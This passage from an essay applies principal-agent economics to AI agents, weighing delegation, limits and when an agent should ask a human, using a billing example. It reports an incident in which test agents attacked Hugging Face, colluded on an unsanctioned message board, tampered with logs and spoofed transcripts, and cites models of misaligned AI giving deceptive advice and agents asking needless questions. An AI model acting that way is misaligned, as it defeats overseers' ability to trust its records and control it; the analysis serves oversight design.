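of that gain, before counting the principal's time. Suppose the billing manager properly studies one choice in ten and the agent's preferred options deliver 80% of the possible value. The right to overrule then adds 2%. If those options deliver only 30%, it adds 7%, because the manager still can't use it on the other nine choices.

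Aghion and Tirole say that overloaded principals endorse many poor projects against their will. Company directors and thesis examiners are often in this position if they get involved only when the finished documents arrive, because by then they only have time to approve them.

However, closer supervision has a drawback in the model: an agent that expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. This matters less for an AI agent that reads the logs as part of its task anyway. Aghion and Tirole also set aside cases where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement. In those cases, more checking simply makes the agent behave better. Copying customer records to a forbidden server is one of those cases, so the argument against close supervision seems weaker for AI agents than for employees.

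An agent can also gain real authority by choosing which options to present. If it asks whether to end the discount now or in December, it hasn't offered the manager the option of keeping it. *Behavioural feasible set* warns about this, and adds that the agent's leanings may come from the company that trained it. It compares versions of an open-weight model before and after alignment training, which fits a model to values its developer has chosen. After training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. A firm that buys such a system can rewrite the instructions but can't redo the training, so it may be unable to remove a bias it finds.

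In some models, formal authority doesn't affect the outcome. The economists Deimen and Szalay describe a firm with two divisions, one better informed than the other. The informed division honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them. The other division accepts the advice, and the outcome is the same as if the informed division had made the decision. *Accept or Reject* shows the same equivalence for yes-or-no decisions when the principal has no information. Whether to copy the discount or drop it is close to a yes-or-no decision, so a manager who hasn't looked at the records may gain nothing by insisting on making it.

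### Asking an agent that slants its answers

When the decision is a matter of degree, asking the agent and delegating to it have different results. Dessein compares the two for an agent with a known bias. The squared-error model, in which θ is the right choice and the agent prefers θ + *b*, can quantify the difference.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the manager asks the agent for θ. If the manager believed exact figures, the agent would add 0.1 to each of them, so the manager learns not to believe them. Only a vaguer report remains credible, which amounts to "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. After "low" the manager picks 0.15, the midpoint of the lower range, and after "high" picks 0.65. An agent that sees θ = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is exactly halfway between those two choices. Below the line it prefers the manager's lower choice and above it the higher one, so it has no reason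 to misreport. The manager's expected loss is

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031

Letting the agent decide would cause a loss of 0.010. The manager loses three times as much by keeping the decision, even though the agent's report is true, if incomplete.

The dividing line lies at ½ − 2*b*, so it moves down as the bias grows and reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or above, the agent would answer "high" whatever it had seen, so the manager learns nothing by asking. At a bias of 0.3, the manager loses 0.083 by deciding uninformed and 0.090 by delegating. Delegation is better than asking only when the bias is below about 0.289.

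But a principal can also delegate with a limit. Suppose the agent may choose anything up to a ceiling of 1 − *b*:

| Who decides | Loss at bias 0.1 | Loss at bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, without asking | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Manager, after the agent's report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Agent, with full discretion | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Agent, up to the ceiling | 0.009 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.3, the ceiling lets the agent keep at most 70% of any undocumented discount. The agent wants to go above 0.7 only when θ is between 0.4 and 1. The midpoint of that range is 0.7, so the ceiling is what the manager would choose knowing only that the agent wanted more. Below the ceiling, the firm still uses what the agent knows. In this model, a large bias is a good reason to limit the agent's discretion, but not to remove it entirely.

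A principal can also limit an agent by keeping a veto. Dessein finds that this typically hurts the principal, but *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this using a model in which the agent sometimes has low-quality projects it wants to carry out. If the prospect of a veto makes the agent drop those projects, and they are common enough, a veto is better than delegation however far apart the two sides' aims are. In the billing project, an agent might stop proposing to merge customer accounts on weak evidence if it expected a refusal, but it wouldn't expect one from a manager who approves nearly everything.

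### Records that the principal can inspect

The billing agent's principal is better able to check the agent's claims than the principal in Dessein's comparison, where the agent can claim anything. The billing agent leaves a log, and most of what it knows comes from files that existed before it started.

Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the recipient can verify it immediately and without effort, and soft if the recipient can only treat it as a suggestion. The line about the legal dispute is almost hard, because the manager can read it in seconds once the agent points to it. The agent's impression that the discount looks deliberate is soft. The claim that nothing else in the files bears on the discount is in between, because the manager could verify it only by searching all the files.

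With hard information, a principal who knows nothing can do more than approve proposals. In one of Aghion and Tirole's examples, one possible project would harm the principal. The principal can refuse every proposal until the agent produces evidence that rules that project out. The manager could likewise refuse to let the agent drop any discount until it has shown where the discount came from. But this requires the manager to identify the danger beforehand.

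Inspecting a small share of decisions can also change who should decide. At a bias of 0.3, if the manager inspects one decision in 13, learns θ and corrects the agent's choice, the average loss from delegation falls to just under the average loss when the manager decides without knowing θ. So Dessein's argument against delegating to a badly biased agent depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can inspect the agent's evidence.

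These calculations assume that the records are true, but an incident in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they always will be. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board, and that agents tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

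One person would need about 29 working weeks to read the messages at a minute each. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. With a perfect link, OpenAI could have collected every message at once, but someone would still have had to work out what the agents were doing and which transcripts to believe.

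This was one incident during a cybersecurity test, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent on a billing project would falsify anything. But it suggests trusting an agent's account of its own conduct less than the material it was given. An agent with read-only access to the old support log can fail to mention the line about the settlement, but it can't delete that line. The firm can protect the record of the agent's actions in a similar way by having separate software keep it.

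### When nobody knows the bias

A principal must know *b* to set the ceiling at 1 − *b*. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* criticises the models of Aghion and Tirole and of Dessein for assuming that the principal knows *b*, which it considers unrealistic for AI systems.

It gives an example in which uncertainty about an agent's aims outweighs the agent's better information. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening is worth 2 on average, so without help she always opens it. Bob learns one value that the box does not hold. If he shared her aims and decided for her, she would get about 2.33 on average. But half the time Bob values opening by 4 more than Alice does, and half the time by 3 less, and she can't tell which. If he decides, she gets about 1.92 on average, less than the 2 she would get without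 him. His two biases nearly cancel out on average, but the first makes him open boxes she would want left shut, and the second makes him leave shut boxes she would want opened.

The paper also proves that a principal willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent must share the agent's preferences almost completely. More precisely, after learning what the agent believes and wants, the principal must rank the available actions as the agent does. Much less agreement is enough for a limited class of decisions, so a firm could trust an agent with rounding charges without trusting it to run the billing department. The firm could also learn about the agent by delegating repeatedly and watching the results. According to the paper, this works less well as the stakes rise, because the firm might discover a problem with the agent only through a disaster.

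In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much information to give an AI that may be either aligned or misaligned. In their main example, a hospital decides which patients should get a risky treatment. It gains 1 for each patient it treats who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each it treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each it leaves untreated. The hospital knows that 40% of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. It gives the AI another fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks the AI how need differs between the groups.

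Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient on average. A misaligned AI can instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so this report is consistent with everything the hospital knows. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient on average, even though it had the final say on every treatment decision.

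The more the AI can tell patients apart, the more good or harm it can do. If the hospital gives it only a fact that singles out slightly under a fifth of patients, the average gain or loss is at most about 0.2. With no such information, both are zero. In this example, the hospital should give the AI the full information if the chance of misalignment is below a third, the restricted information if it is between a third and a half, and nothing if it is higher. The billing firm could similarly let the agent's findings change the treatment of at most ten out of a hundred undocumented discounts, so the agent can get at most ten wrong.

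This is the clearest case for limiting an agent because of its private knowledge, since the same information makes an aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful. But Fudenberg and Liang assume that the misaligned AI's goals are the exact opposite of the hospital's. An agent with only a bias towards preserving old discounts would do much less damage, so these probabilities are too cautious for it.

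The hospital also knew how many patients needed treatment. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know how often different cases will come up and wants to keep the worst possible loss small. With fixed limits, full discretion is the best rule for any bias up to 0.5. Any fixed rule that lets the decision respond to the agent's knowledge leaves at least one case in which the agent gets exactly what it wants. The loss in that case is *b*², so no other fixed rule can guarantee a smaller loss. The ceiling of 0.7 reduced the average loss because every value of θ was equally likely, so the principal needs some knowledge of the cases to set a useful limit.

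A principal can improve the guarantee by setting the limits partly at random. Under the optimal rule that He, Li and colleagues derive, the agent may always choose a fixed default, may never choose anything slightly above it, and may sometimes choose from a range of much higher actions. The gap prevents the agent from always choosing slightly more than it should, because it has to pick between the default and a large increase, which it prefers only when θ is high enough. At a bias of 0.5, this reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. The same rule remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias. A firm with an AI agent is closer to that position, though it would still have to know the direction of the bias.

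All of these results also assume that the agent can't act outside its limits. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged their messages even though, as noze reports, they were meant to stay isolated. For agents like those, an instruction to keep at most 70% of a discount isn't enough, and the firm would have to enforce it with software permissions and check that the permissions hold. The firm could also test an agent before giving it real work, since how much a principal knows about an agent's bias depends partly on how much testing somebody has done.

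### Copies that make the same mistake

The people in Hayek's argument knew different things, and they also made different mistakes. If one merchant wrongly thought that tin was about to become plentiful, others could bet against him. Twenty copies of one AI model may have read different files, but because they have the same training, they will probably misread similar things in the same way.

Simple statistics show how much variety matters. Let each of *n* agents make an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. If the firm averages their answers, the variance of the error is

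σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging across 20 agents removes 95% of the variance if there is no correlation between them, but only 19% if the correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, adding more copies can't raise the reduction above 20%.

In the billing case, suppose an agent has a 5% chance of taking "settlement" to mean the payment of an invoice. If 20 agents err independently, at least one will probably make this mistake, but the others will disagree with it and somebody can investigate. If the agents always make the mistake together, there is a 5% chance that all 20 are wrong and that comparing their answers reveals nothing. The same applies to a supervising model that checks the agent's work. If the checker has the same 5% chance of error but errs independently, both will be wrong once in 400 cases, compared with once in 20 if it always shares the agent's misreading.

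A bias that is small in one project can therefore be serious in a firm that uses the same model for everything. A project manager might reasonably accept a 5% risk of breaking one settlement, but the firm's directors might not accept a 5% risk of breaking 20 at once. Copies of a model don't always behave alike, since they start from different instructions and see different material. About 500 of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident apparently took no part in the attack. But a limit on the whole group, such as a cap on how many discounts the agents may drop in total each week, would give the firm time to notice a shared mistake.

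### What limits throw away

Limiting an agent's authority also stops it from using knowledge that would have helped. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital avoids bad advice by giving the AI no information, but it also misses a gain of 0.4 per patient that an aligned AI could have provided.

In the squared-error model, a ceiling of 0.7 on an agent with no bias raises the average loss by 0.009, because the agent sometimes sees that the right choice is higher and can't make it. If the bias is 0.3, the ceiling lowers the average loss by 0.036. The ceiling is therefore worth having if the chance of that bias is above 20%. Giving the decision to an uninformed manager is better than full discretion only if the chance is above about 93%, and it is never better than the ceiling. So a moderate suspicion of bias can justify limiting the agent's authority without justifying taking the decision away.

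If the firm doesn't know which way the agent is biased, it needs a floor at 0.3 as well as a ceiling, because a ceiling doesn't stop the agent from dropping too much. Together the two limits lose the firm 0.018 if the agent has no bias, which is more than a ceiling alone would lose. They are worth having only if the chance of a 0.3 bias in either direction is above a third.

These averages don't show that the errors caused by limits fall in unusual cases, which are often the ones where local knowledge matters most. The legal settlement requires the firm to keep the whole 15% discount, so θ is 1, and a ceiling of 0.7 would cut the discount to 10.5%. In the model this is an error of 0.3, but the customer's lawyers would presumably call it a breach of the settlement. Jensen and Meckling's complaint about crude rules applies here, since whoever set the ceiling didn't know about the dispute.

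Aghion and Tirole describe one way to reduce this cost. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can stop or reverse the action later, at some expense. The principal then steps in only when the loss is large enough to justify that expense. This works well when the agent has kept a discount, because the firm can end it next month and lose only a small part of the 2,000 dollars a year. It works much less well when the agent has dropped a discount, because the customer may have gone to court by the time the firm steps in.

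The firm could also let the agent exceed the ceiling only if it cites a record, written before the project began, that shows why the firm owes the customer more. The line in the support log would meet that condition, and the manager could check it in a few seconds. An agent that merely preferred to keep old discounts would usually have no such record to cite.

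## What the human knows that the agent does not, and when the agent should ask

Requiring the agent to cite a record works only if somebody wrote the reason down. Suppose the discount came from a phone call instead of a legal settlement. The account manager promised the customer 15% off after a run of wrong bills, and the firm now hopes the same customer will sign a much larger contract. Neither the promise nor the hoped-for contract appears in the agent's 500,000 tokens. For this decision, the agent is in the position of Hayek's distant planner because it lacks the local knowledge of the account manager, who is the "man on the spot."

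Hayek argued that decisions should be left to whoever has the local knowledge, and that is often the human. People at a firm know its goals, its relationships with customers, and events that nobody recorded.

In the model of limited absorption, the human started with no knowledge that the agent lacked. Suppose instead that the right choice is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one that only the agent has seen and one that only the manager knows, with every value of each equally likely. If the agent has no bias, it and the manager are equally good at deciding alone, because each has to guess the other's number. The expected loss is 1/48, or about 0.021. One yes-or-no answer about the missing number reduces this to about 0.005, whichever of them receives the answer. Who should decide then depends on whose knowledge is easier to pass on. The account manager can explain the promise in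 a sentence, while the agent's information might take the manager hours to read. That favours giving the manager's knowledge to the agent, if somebody realises that the agent needs it.

A new employee would pick up some of this knowledge from colleagues. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that human delegation depends on this kind of learning. Subordinates absorb an organisation's purposes through training and unwritten custom, and a manager can find out by talking to them whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues don't think an AI agent reliably learns in any of these ways, so the principal has to spell out what an employee would have absorbed. For example, an agent may know from its training how firms usually treat loyal customers, but not what this firm promised a particular customer.

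### A household that learns what it wants

Kiesling, the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin argue in a paper that AI agents move Hayek's knowledge problem into the relationship between the principal and the agent. Kiesling's summary, *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, gives the example of a household with an electric car, solar panels and a smart thermostat. Overnight, an agent buys electricity, schedules the car's charging, adjusts the heat pump and weighs changing prices against the family's comfort. In the morning the car is charged and the bill is lower than it would have been, but the family wonders what the agent did and why.

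The family still has the local knowledge, such as who has to leave early and who feels the cold, but the agent now acts in the market. The family enters some of what it knows as settings and limits, and the agent's model infers more. The rest comes out only when the family sees a result and says, "That's not what I meant". Kiesling and her co-authors therefore argue that stating preferences and learning what they are becomes harder than carrying out the trades. Even an agent that had read every email the family ever sent could not find a preference that nobody had formed yet.

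Kiesling's later Knowledge Problem post, *what transactive energy already knows*, describes a year-long trial in which more than a hundred households joined a local electricity market. Those paying real-time prices saved 27% on their bills and cut their peak demand by 15 to 17%. Kiesling says that bidding by devices such as thermostats and water heaters reveals preferences people never fully state in advance. This is encouraging, but she acknowledges that the system was not built for AI. A family that feels cold can also change the thermostat the same evening, while a firm that wrongly drops a discount may lose the customer before it can correct the mistake.

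In a reply to a reader on Knowledge Problem, one of the paper's authors has since admitted overstating how little people can say beforehand. People can set some parameters, then correct the agent by trial and error if they dislike the outcome. With that change, the argument mostly supports giving agents small, reversible tasks at first, and is a weaker reason to keep decisions from them.

Trial and error also requires the principal to notice the errors. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure in Reddit posts about AI agents and asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures that users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions about described scenarios, so they don't measure how often people miss real failures, but they suggest that correction may work least well for the most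 severe failures.

### Why people interrupt agents and why agents stop

Anthropic's study of Claude Code gives some idea of what each side lacks. From samples of 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns, it lists these common reasons:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
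| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The 32% fits the view that users often know something the agent needs. But it combines missing context with corrections, and a user who corrects an obvious bug may have no local knowledge. The 5% who changed their requirements come closest to Kiesling's family, though they could also have been responding to news unrelated to the agent. Claude's most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice, which often means asking what the user wants, whereas an agent that lacks a password has already identified exactly what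 it needs.

Claude made the classifications, as it did elsewhere in the study. Anthropic also found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The table can't include times when Claude should have stopped and didn't.

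### When a question is worth its cost

Let *L* be the loss from a wrong decision, *e*ₐ the chance that the agent gets it wrong alone, *e*ₕ the chance that the decision is wrong after the human has answered, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking pays when

*L* · (*e*ₐ − *e*ₕ) > *c*

Suppose a wrong decision costs $2,000 and a question costs $50, for ten minutes of the manager's time and the interruption. The rule gives opposite answers for the discount and for a routine that rounds charges:

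| | Discount | Rounding routine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is wrong | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that the human is wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Expected loss avoided by asking | $560 | −$60 |
| Gain after paying for the question | $510 | −$110 |

The agent should ask about the discount but not about the rounding, because a manager who has looked at unfamiliar code for ten minutes is more likely than the agent to get the rounding wrong. An hour with the code might reduce the manager's chance of error to 1%, but that would cost $300 and avoid an expected loss of only $80.

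Uncertainty alone is not enough reason for the agent to ask. With the error rates for the discount, asking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $179. If a mistake broke a settlement and cost $50,000, asking would be worthwhile even if the answer lowered the chance of error by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

An agent that asks about every choice can therefore leave the firm worse off than one that never asks. Suppose 40 of the 400 choices resemble the discount, the other 360 resemble the rounding, and each has $2,000 at stake. Asking only about the 40 gains the firm $20,400. Also asking about the other 360 loses $39,600 on those choices, which leaves the firm $19,200 worse off than if the agent had never asked.

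The human's error rate also depends on which human answers. The billing manager may know no more about the phone call than the agent does, while the account manager could settle the matter. If the account manager has left the firm, the agent may pay $50 to ask someone who can only guess.

The loss *L* should be whatever remains after the firm has corrected a mistake. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions by agents built on its models are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For most of the others, the loss might be no more than the effort of redoing the work, if somebody notices the mistake in time. The cost *c* should include any delay while the agent waits for an answer, and this delay grows quickly when one manager answers many agents.

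### Looking for the answer first

An agent can search for an answer, or do work that doesn't depend on it, before asking the human. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, by Wang, Liu and Wang, models this choice for several agents that share one human. In each period, an agent can search its records or do other work, and it can also send the human a question. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

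The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the answer. Let *p* be the chance that they do, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ)

Each failed search is evidence that the answer isn't there. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second, 14% for the third, 8% for the fourth and 4% for the fifth. If the billing agent has searched the logs five times for the origin of the discount, a sixth search will probably be a waste of time.

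When the agent should stop searching depends on how much a successful search would save. In one of the paper's examples, each search counts as a loss of 0.1, and finding the answer would save the human's effort and an expected wait, together worth 3. An agent that has already asked and is waiting should make the fifth search, which saves 0.13 on average, but not the sixth, which saves 0.07. How many searches it should make before asking depends on the loss from interrupting the human. If that loss is 1.5 or less, it should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If it is 8, it should ask after three failed searches.

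An agent can be right to ask sooner when it has other work to do, because the answer may arrive while it works, whereas a search would take time away from that work. In another example, the chance that the human ends up answering rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one extra piece of work. Early questions also waste less of the human's time if the agent can withdraw them when it finds the answer. When the billing agent sees the discount, it should perhaps ask about it right away, then move on to the old invoices. A firm that judges its agents by how rarely they ask would discourage early questions.

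With several agents, it might seem sensible to give each question a score and have the manager answer the highest first. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score based on each task alone always gives the right order. Their example needs three questions, which could be these in the billing case:

| Question | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tax code applies | 4 | 75% |
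| Whether to keep the discount | 1 | 10% |
| Which logo to print | 0.5 | 0% |

A third question can change which of two others the manager should answer first, even if nothing about those two changes. If only the tax code and discount questions are open, the manager should answer the tax question first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 rather than 6.135. If the logo question is open too, the manager should start with the discount, for an expected total cost of 7.360 rather than 7.650. Meanwhile, an agent can search for the tax code, which it will find three times in four, leaving the manager free to deal with the logo. If the manager answered the tax question first, the discount and logo questions would probably both still need an answer.

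The paper proposes a policy that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Compared with three crude rules, its cost was 18% lower than always asking the most urgent question, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Compared with a policy that weighs searching against asking but ignores the other tasks, its cost was only 1.1% lower, though the difference grew to 12% in larger simulations with 48 tasks. With only a few agents, most of the benefit therefore comes from each one choosing sensibly between searching and asking, and coordination becomes more valuable as the number of agents grows.

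The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. In a trial, real AI agents choosing suppliers recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 that had not found the requirement. But the researchers had designed the documents so that this would happen, and a script that always gave the right answer played the human. The assumption fails if a manager is wrong about rounding 8% of the time, or if an agent finds the word "settlement" and misreads it. The agents in the model also always know that something is missing, and they never act on a guess. An agent that doesn't notice a gap in its knowledge won't consider whether to search or ask.

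### Driverless cars that ask for advice

Driverless taxis already ask humans for help. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A car asks when it can't safely decide something itself, such as whether to leave a blocked lane. It can use or reject the advice.

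Other companies' ratios vary a lot. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 cars per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, but only three in Saudi Arabia. Its competitor Pony AI had 20 per operator. Waymo's ratio may have changed since February, because The Last Driver License Holder's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) put its fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October.

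Waymo did not disclose how often its cars request help, but its staffing gives a rough upper limit. If every answer took one minute and the 70 assistants did nothing else, they could answer 4,200 questions an hour, or 1.4 per car if all 3,000 cars were on the road. The real number is presumably lower, because the assistants need spare time to answer cars in traffic quickly.

In this arrangement the agent, a car, has most of the local knowledge because it is at the scene, while the human assistant relies on what the car sends. The human mainly contributes judgement about unusual situations, and the car still makes the final decision. This is roughly the opposite of having the agent propose and a human approve.

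The cars are good evidence that one person can assist dozens of agents when the questions are short and the agents can tell that they need help. The billing agent may not notice that it needs help, because an undocumented discount doesn't stop it the way a blocked lane stops a car. It can copy or drop the discount and carry on without asking.

### Gaps that do not stop the work

The asking rule fails if the agent misjudges its own chance of error. Suppose it estimates a 3% chance of being wrong about the discount, when the true figure is 30%. It will calculate that asking avoids an expected loss of only $20, less than the $50 cost of asking, and decide alone. At the true error rate, asking would have avoided an expected loss of $560.

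*AM-Bench* (2026) tested what agents do when part of their instructions is missing or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many agents stopped to ask for the information they needed. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0. The agents usually finished the job but broke a limit that nobody had made clear to them. This is probably because an agent can't get far without a goal, but it can finish a task without knowing every limit on how to do it, such as the account manager's promise.

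*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. An AI model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each request in their own words and could leave things out. On average, agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the simulated users' requests. The agents asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and 24% of those concerned something the user had omitted.

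Making agents ask more did not solve this. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' requests went from 43% to 42%. Among the runs that lost points, omitted requirements were the sole cause in only 17%, while in 60% the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. Better questions would therefore have recovered only part of the loss. The users were also simulated and could draw on the full original instruction, so real users might give different answers.

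The simulated users also often missed failures. When the agent delivered its result, they judged 56% of failed action tasks, such as sending an offer, to be done. This fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. Some of these "failures" were cases where the agent had correctly stopped because the user wanted to review a draft. Even so, the drop suggests that a family or firm that corrects its agent by trial and error should check what the agent did as well as what it reported.

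Agents also ask questions they don't need to. In *LHAW* (2026), an AI judge found that GPT-5.2, an older model, asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, the judge found too little clarification in 26% of trials with questions, and in 48% of those where the task failed. Better questions might not have saved those tasks, since harder tasks could lead to both too little clarification and failure. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software work, extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because the irrelevant answers they add to the agent's context offset any useful information. So a general instruction to ask more often will probably produce many needless questions along with the useful ones.

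An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response to a vague request from asking a question and from showing no sign of having noticed the problem. The billing agent might write that it kept the discount because it found no reason to end it. The manager could read that in a few seconds while the work continued. For a choice the firm can easily reverse, this is often better than a question. But the agent still has to notice that it is making an assumption, and a list of 400 assumptions would be hard to read carefully.

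### Settling purposes and limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the principal do more of the work before the agent starts. In their example, a research leader's AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would save little time. If she only reviewed general patterns afterwards, she could discover too late that the agent had discussed unpublished work with a journalist. They suggest that she write down beforehand what the agent is for, what it must not do, and when it must escalate a decision to her. She would later read its records and revise these instructions.

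The instructions should include purposes as well as rules. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a self-driving car that responds correctly to every reason to brake, merge or give way, but still ignores the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The billing firm could likewise tell its agent that keeping long-standing customers matters more than recovering small sums. The agent still wouldn't know about the phone call, but it would have a reason to look more carefully before dropping the discount.

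An escalation rule can also work when the agent doesn't realise that it is uncertain. The firm could require the agent to ask about any price reduction not backed by a contract. The agent would then have to ask about the discount even if it was sure that the discount was left over from an old promotion. Separate software could check for missing contract references in case the agent concealed or overlooked them. If the manager spends two hours on such instructions, at $300 an hour, they cost $600, which the firm recovers once they prompt two questions as valuable as the one about the discount.

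Baum and colleagues argue for this on philosophical grounds but do not measure how well it works. As with instructions for a summary, somebody has to foresee which kinds of case matter. Suppose the account manager had also promised never to change the layout of the customer's invoices, because the customer's software reads them. A rule about prices would not cover that promise, and the firm would probably learn of it from a complaint. The manager could then add a rule about layouts for the next project. A rule to ask about anything a customer might notice would have covered the promise the first time, but it could also apply to most of the 400 choices, and asking about all of them would cost $20,000.
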